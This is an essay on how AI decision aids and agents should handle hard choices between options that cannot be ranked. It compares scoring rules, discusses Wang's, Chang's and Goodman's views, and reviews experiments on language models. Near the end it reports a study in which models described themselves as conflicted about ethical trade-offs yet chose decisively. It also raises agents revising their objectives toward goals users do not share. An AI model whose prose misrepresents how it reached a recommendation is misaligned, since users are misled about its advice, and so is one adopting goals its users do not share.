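The simplest method gives each good a fixed weight, adds up the weighted scores and recommends the option with the highest total. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang describes how a self-driving car does this. At every step, the planning software scores the possible paths on safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, combines the scores into one penalty and takes the path with the lowest penalty. Engineers set the weights using test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights are morally right.

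Pareto optimisation compares options without weights. It removes an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and lists the rest. Wang's example is a study of how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing reduces differences between regions, but lengthens transport and raises the risk to the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies on US records, dropped those that another policy beat on every count, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

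For the four jobs, the Pareto list and the maximal set both contain A, B and C. But the Pareto list ignores what the job seeker knows about her weights. Suppose A, B and D are on offer, and D scores 4 on both goods. The Pareto list includes D because D has more time than A and more achievement than B. Maximality removes D because it is worth less than A and B under every weight she accepts.

Outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began to develop in the 1960s, can classify two options as incomparable. In a typical version, one option outranks another if it does at least as well on goods that carry enough of the total weight, and is not too far behind on any other good. Two options are incomparable if neither outranks the other.

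Suppose the two goods have equal weights, an option needs 60% of the weight to outrank another, and a deficit of more than five points on either good blocks it. Then A outranks A-minus and every other pair is incomparable, as under maximality. If the weight on achievement rises to 0.6, A also outranks C, which it trails by four points on time, but not B, which it trails by ten. The designer's cut-offs therefore affect which pairs are incomparable. The method can also produce cycles. With three equally weighted goods, it would rank X, Y and Z in the same cycle as the person who counts goods.

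A person can describe the jobs to a language model in her own words, and its prose answer may discuss how the goods conflict before recommending a job. Wang regards such a model as playing the part of a decision-maker, because it predicts text rather than weighing objectives of its own, but this matters little to someone who follows the advice.

### The candidate rules side by side

The table applies five rules to the four jobs. Its third column shows what happens if A's employer adds a point of achievement.

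| Rule | Jobs it permits | Jobs it permits if A improves | What the aid must know about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | A or B, as a tie | A | Her scores for each good |
| Worst case | C | C | Her scores, her range of weights and a meaningful zero for each good |
| Maximality | A, B or C | A, B or C | Which jobs she strictly prefers to which |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A or B | Her scores and her range of weights |
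| Satisficing, with a minimum of 5 on each good | C | C | Her minimum for each good |

The equal-weights rule ignores how she weighs the goods, yet one extra point is enough for it to require A. The worst-case rule and satisficing also return a single job, but which one depends on where she sets a zero or a minimum. Only maximality and E-admissibility still permit either job after the improvement.

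An aid could find her range of weights by asking two questions. It would offer her B or another job that scores 2 on time and some number *a* on achievement. It would then ask for the highest *a* at which she would surely still take B, and the lowest at which she would surely take the other job. The two jobs are worth the same when the weight on achievement is

*w* = 10 / (*a* + 8).

Answers of 6.3 and 25.3 give weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This method resembles the experimental choice lists that let people say they were unsure. The answers will be rough, and small errors can change which options are allowed. If she said 20 instead of 25.3, the range of weights would start at 0.36 instead of 0.3, and E-admissibility would no longer allow the job with 13 on time and nothing on achievement.

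### Why a single optimiser misses gaps

Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers cannot identify a gap. A weighted score gives every option a number, and of two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A Pareto list does not help, because it mixes three kinds of case:

- **Clear preferences.** Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on the list, since each is better in some respect, but nobody hesitates between them.
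- **Ties.** Three apples and four oranges may be exactly as good, for a particular shopper, as one apple and seven oranges.
- **Gaps.** Another shopper may be unable to rank the same two bundles.

If all we have is the list, we cannot use the small-improvement test to tell whether the shopper was indifferent or torn. In either case, both bundles stay on the list after we add an apple to the first.

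Wang also rejects treating a choice as hard when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options, since an even spread can also come from a tie or from uncertainty. Training a model on several aims at once doesn't help either, because the training still combines them into one reward.

According to Wang, three problems follow. The first, blockage, is that developers cannot align a system with several values by finding the correct weights if no exact weights are correct. This holds even if all ethics experts agree and are certain, since they might agree that a range of weights is permissible. Moral theories with a single value or a strict order of priority avoid the problem, but few people want to build those into AI systems.

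The second problem, untrustworthiness, is the weakest of the three. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If the student had found this easy, we would suspect something was wrong with him, and we may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. But people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot identify gaps, as Wang acknowledges, and a calculation that ignores a gap is wrong whether or not anyone feels uneasy about it.

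The third problem, unreliability, concerns systems that learn from people's choices. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about the choice, and the data look the same in each case. Wang doubts that researchers could fix this by adding an "incommensurable" answer to surveys, because most people could not reliably tell a gap from a tie or from uncertainty. That may be too pessimistic, since people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment gave informative answers when they could choose "indifferent" or "don't know". But "don't know" may still cover both gaps and uncertainty.

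### Several weightings instead of one

As a remedy, Wang proposes giving an agent several scoring models, each with slightly different weights. If all of them favour the same option, the agent prefers it. If all of them score two options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the choice is hard. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a torn person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking.

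For the job seeker, this is again the range of weights. Models with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 both rank A above A-minus, but they rank A and B differently. These two models are enough to compare any pair of jobs, because a job that ranks above another at both ends of the range also ranks above it everywhere in between.

The two models are not enough for a longer list of jobs. If C scored 8 on both goods, it would be best only at weights near the middle of the range, so neither model would rank it first. An agent that kept only the jobs some model ranks first would drop C without good reason. The designer therefore has to include intermediate weights, which leads to E-admissibility, or keep every job unless a single rival beats it under all the models, which leads to maximality.

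The remedy also depends on the models' weights matching the job seeker's own range, which someone still has to find out. If the weights ran only from 0.48 to 0.52, all the models would rank the improved A above B, and the agent would report a clear preference that the job seeker does not have.

Wang distinguishes the proposal from robust optimisation, an engineering method that also uses a range of weights but assumes that one of them is correct. The proposal is untested, and would probably be slower and more expensive to run than a system with a single score. It does show that the argument against optimisers should be limited to systems with one objective, which cannot represent a gap, since a system can do so by comparing the results of several objectives.

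### Handing the choice back

Identifying a gap does not settle the choice. For Wang, resolving a hard choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as Sartre's student might do by deciding what kind of person to be. No known technology lets an AI agent revise its objectives in this way. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but only within a framework that people designed for human purposes. An agent that could revise its objectives might adopt goals its users do not share, and its decisions would be harder to explain.

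This second problem mostly affects agents that act without supervision, because a person using a decision aid can make the choice herself.

Chang bases a design on this in *Human in the Loop!*. Machines should recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par. Wang quotes her as saying that the machine should then "halt its processing and await human input". She thinks that a machine may toss a coin under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, but that parity never permits this, so the machine needs a person who can commit to one of the options.

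*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes Chang's project to build such a system, which has a one-year grant and uses toy models. In recruitment, the software would rank candidates by set criteria and flag hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would clarify which values matter most, and its answer would also shape later decisions. The project also includes a prototype app in which a language model helps people with personal choices. It checks whether a choice is hard, goes through the values at stake and asks for a commitment.

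Carrying a committee's answer forward to later decisions needs care. Suppose the committee cannot rank an experienced candidate against a more creative one and chooses the experienced one. If that choice was arbitrary, software that then gives experience more weight turns it into a standing preference.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws the stronger conclusion that there are choices AI cannot and should not resolve. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number. If options can be on a par, no such number represents what a person values, and a system that tries to infer one from her behaviour will fail. Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that is supposed to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and three common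 conditions cannot in general be met together. Goodman concludes that people have to commit to one definition.

The example shows that somebody must choose a definition, but not that the definitions are on a par, since one may be better for hiring and another for lending. The general argument also conflates two claims, because a system could detect a gap and pick an option even though a single number cannot represent the gap. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, says that an algorithm for telling us what to do in such cases would be easy to write. The objection is that we would give up the power to shape our own lives, which is a reason not to delegate a choice rather than a limit on what AI can do.

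Wang has several criticisms of Chang and Goodman:

- Chang does not say which kind of AI she means, and Goodman covers only supervised and reinforcement learning. Neither deals with the fact that an advanced language model can describe a choice as hard and explain why.
- Neither explains why machines must recognise hard choices when nobody demanded this of earlier software.
- Both define hard choices in terms of reasons, but no current AI responds to reasons. It only produces behaviour that fits them.
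- Neither offers a constructive proposal.

The first criticism is fair. The second can be answered for a decision aid, because an aid that reports a preference the person does not have gives her false information about herself. The third matters less for an aid, because the reasons are the person's own and the software only has to detect when she cannot rank the options. The Oxford project is at least the start of a constructive proposal.

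A designer can have the aid hand a choice back to the user without first settling the dispute over what a gap in the ranking is. If Chang is right, only the user can commit to an option. If the options are incomparable or "better" is vague, she may pick among them, so asking her is fine. If she just doesn't know which option is better, the aid should help her find out more before she decides.

### The case against completing her preferences

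An aid could avoid all this by choosing a weight for her and recommending the best job. Raskoff's *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* gives a reason not to. A nudge is a small change in how options appear that predictably affects what people choose, such as putting healthier food where diners notice it first. If a person has no settled way of trading off the things she values, a nudge settles the trade-off for her. She then loses what Raskoff calls formative autonomy, the chance to decide how to weigh her values or what kind of person to be. Defenders say that nudges respect autonomy because they lead people to better choices and still let them decide, but this assumes that people already have a settled way of making these trade-offs.

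The loss can happen in two ways. If a nudge steers someone into law, she may drift, practising for years without ever deciding that law suited her better than the alternative. Or she may adapt and come to prefer law because it is what she does. Raskoff thinks adapting is arguably worse, since somebody else has in effect given her the preference. The examples are mostly medical, such as whether to continue chemotherapy that is unlikely to work or enter a hospice, and whether to get a cochlear implant late in life.

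Placing one job at the top of a screen and labelling it "recommended" is a nudge of this kind. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares such systems to well-meaning parents who have a fixed idea of what their child should become. An aid that gives everyone equal weights moves all its users in the same direction, and it reaches more people than a parent or a single adviser could.

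An aid can't avoid all influence, since any list has a first item, but it can shuffle the order. The argument is also much weaker for small choices. Few people define themselves by choosing oatmeal over pancakes, and Raskoff accepts that not every loss of formative autonomy is wrong overall. The argument also doesn't forbid an aid from picking when a user asks it to. Someone who dislikes being torn may reasonably want a single answer, provided the aid presents it as a pick and doesn't claim to have discovered what she really prefers.

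### Advice over several sessions

Leaving the choice to her creates a different problem if the aid has no record of her earlier choices. Suppose she asks about exchanging A for B, and a year later about exchanging B for A-minus. Both times the aid finds a gap and tells her she may take either job. If she moves each time, the aid's answers will have led her through the simple money pump, even though each was correct.

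To prevent the loss, the aid has to record that she turned down A. It can then apply one of the rules that take account of earlier choices, and advise her to keep B.

Those rules should apply only where her present preferences leave the choice open, so the aid needs to ask whether her weights have changed before it consults the record. If she does not want a company to store her career choices, the aid could instead ask at the start of each session which options she has recently passed up.

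A language model can cause the same loss even if it recommends only one option each time. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied seven models on four tasks and found that their choices often formed cycles. A mixture of several consistent rankings often explained these cycles better than a single scale of value with random errors. Suppose a model follows one of two rankings in each session, with equal chances. From best to worst, one is B, A, A-minus and the other is A, A-minus, B. The model then has a one-in-four chance of advising her to leave A for B and, in a later session, to leave B for A-minus.

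### Tests of advice given as a set

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested software that offers people a short list of options instead of one answer. In their experiment, 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

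An AI agent rated every possible move, and the system let the player choose only the top-rated move or others with ratings close to it. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled how close the ratings had to be. At 1, players could make any move, and near 0 they could usually make only the top-rated one. At the best setting, players did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the agent alone. With settings around 0.1, players did significantly better than both.

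So people can add something to a machine's shortlist, at least in this game. But the game has a single score, so the ranking of moves has no gaps, and the moves on the list are nearly tied. The options on the job seeker's list differ widely, and there is no score to show afterwards which one was right. The players also had to choose from the list, whereas people can normally ignore an aid's advice.

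Some research compares giving people a recommendation with giving them information to help them decide for themselves. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on medical emergencies, reports earlier evidence that people thought harder about an AI system's output when they saw only its explanations than when they also saw its recommendation. This gives some support to showing the job seeker what favours each job, though it is unclear whether she would be happier with her choice.

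### How language models handle such choices

Recent tests suggest that language models seldom leave a choice open unless prompted to. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model OSS-120B. The researchers gave each model a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. The ranking settles the answer if each item in one bundle can be paired with a worse item in the other. Otherwise, the correct answer is that the ranking does not settle it.

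When the ranking did not settle which bundle was better, the models said they could not decide in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking. In at least 80% of cases they chose the bundle with the single highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle contained more than 20 items, and they rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. The researchers retested two of the models on a story about someone choosing dishes. Both answered every question correctly when the ranking settled it, but they almost never left the question open when it did not.

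In another task, the researchers gave the models a list of comparisons among 100 items and asked about two items that no chain of comparisons connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised this at most 13% of the time. When the researchers added the answer "there is not enough information to decide", all four models were right every time. But Claude also began choosing that answer when a chain did settle the question, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33%. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 100%. Adding a "cannot decide" option is therefore not a reliable way to detect when the comparisons leave two items unranked.

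These tasks measure whether a model notices that it lacks information about a person's preferences, which differs slightly from noticing that the preferences themselves are incomplete. The person in the bundle task may have a complete ranking that the researchers did not reveal. Still, a model that fills in missing information with its own rule will do the same when the preferences are incomplete. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

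Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested choices closer to real gaps in ranking. They asked nine models which of two patients should receive a kidney, using questions that earlier researchers had put to people. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People chose the less popular patient about 17% of the time, and the models between 0.2% and 6%. When offered a coin flip as a third answer, the models chose it much less often than people did. Rewording it as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

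The researchers then trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people. With the coin flip available, training raised the models' accuracy in predicting further decisions from 41–46% to 56–66%. The models also began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. An aid like this would hand back many choices that people find easy and decide for them in many cases that they find hard.

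A model's prose can also be a poor guide to its recommendation. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* summarises a study in which leading models described themselves as conflicted about ethical trade-offs but then chose decisively. A reader may assume that the model weighed the conflict, when the recommendation may come from a fixed order of priorities.

For now, it seems better to let a language model conduct the conversation and have ordinary code compare the options. The model could help the job seeker describe her goods, score the jobs and find her range of weights, and the code could then apply the chosen rule. The designer has to write the rule for gaps in the ranking in advance. When Hosseini and colleagues let models write programs for the undetermined bundle questions, the models built in the same assumption and were wrong every time.

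### Which premises favour which rule

The right rule depends largely on the information the aid has. If the job seeker accepts only one weighting, a weighted score is correct, and the aid can check this by asking whether a small improvement to A would settle her choice. Equal weights are right only if that weighting is 0.5. If she can compare pairs of jobs but has no scores she trusts, only maximality is usable. If she trusts her scores, and they already include the value she puts on balance, E-admissibility gives better advice because it also rules out C.

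Satisficing suits offers that arrive one at a time, as long as the aid compares each new offer with any still open. The worst-case rule is harder to justify as a default, but someone who wants to be cautious and whose goods are measured on scales with a meaningful zero can use it to choose among the remaining jobs.

A person who accepts Gustafsson's money-pump argument against gaps should want a complete ranking. But the argument does not imply that the ranking should use a weight of 0.5 rather than 0.6, so it does not justify a designer in choosing the weight for her. An aid could help her settle on a weight, and after that it would have no gaps to report.

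An adviser does not have to choose between maximality and E-admissibility in the way that an agent acting alone does, because it can show an option together with the case against it. For the job seeker, it could proceed as follows:

1. Ask for her scores and her range of weights, and remove every job that another available job beats. This removes A-minus.
2. Remove any remaining job that is worse than one she turned down earlier, unless her preferences have changed.
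3. Show the weights at which each remaining job comes first. A is best above 0.5, B is best below 0.5, and C is never best.
4. Ask whether the scores leave anything out. If she says that she wants a balanced life, adjust them and start again.
5. Leave the choice to her, or pick for her if she asks, and record the result.

The third step also addresses the complaint that maximality permits too much. In the example with eleven jobs that trade the two goods point for point, every job passes the first step, but the first job on the list is best at every weight above 0.5 and the last is best at every weight below it. She can then see that the main question is whether achievement matters more to her than time.

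Returning the choice to the user is sometimes impractical. Wang points out that it would be dangerous for a self-driving car to pass every hard choice to its passenger, and that algorithmic trading is probably also too fast for this. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) adds two other reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. Each decision may be too small to bother anyone with, as with a single online advertisement, or it may be part of a calculation too large for people, such as matching many kidney donors with patients.

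In such cases the system has to pick. It can still first remove any option that is worse than another, then use a tie-breaking rule its users chose in advance, and keep a record of its choices. The record matters more here than for an adviser, because a system that picks at random thousands of times will eventually go from A to B to A-minus, a slightly worse version of A. Chang's objection to coin flips doesn't rule out random tie-breaking here, because it concerns only how the options relate to each other, not outside considerations such as saving time.

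Nobody has tested most of this design. The experiments on sets of options used a single score, the tests of language models did not let people use the advice, and the Oxford project was planned around toy models. A useful experiment would give people real options that differ on several goods, over several sessions, and compare a single recommendation with a list. These choices would have no correct answer to score against, but researchers could count how often people end up with something worse than an option they gave up, and ask them some months later whether they stand by their choices.
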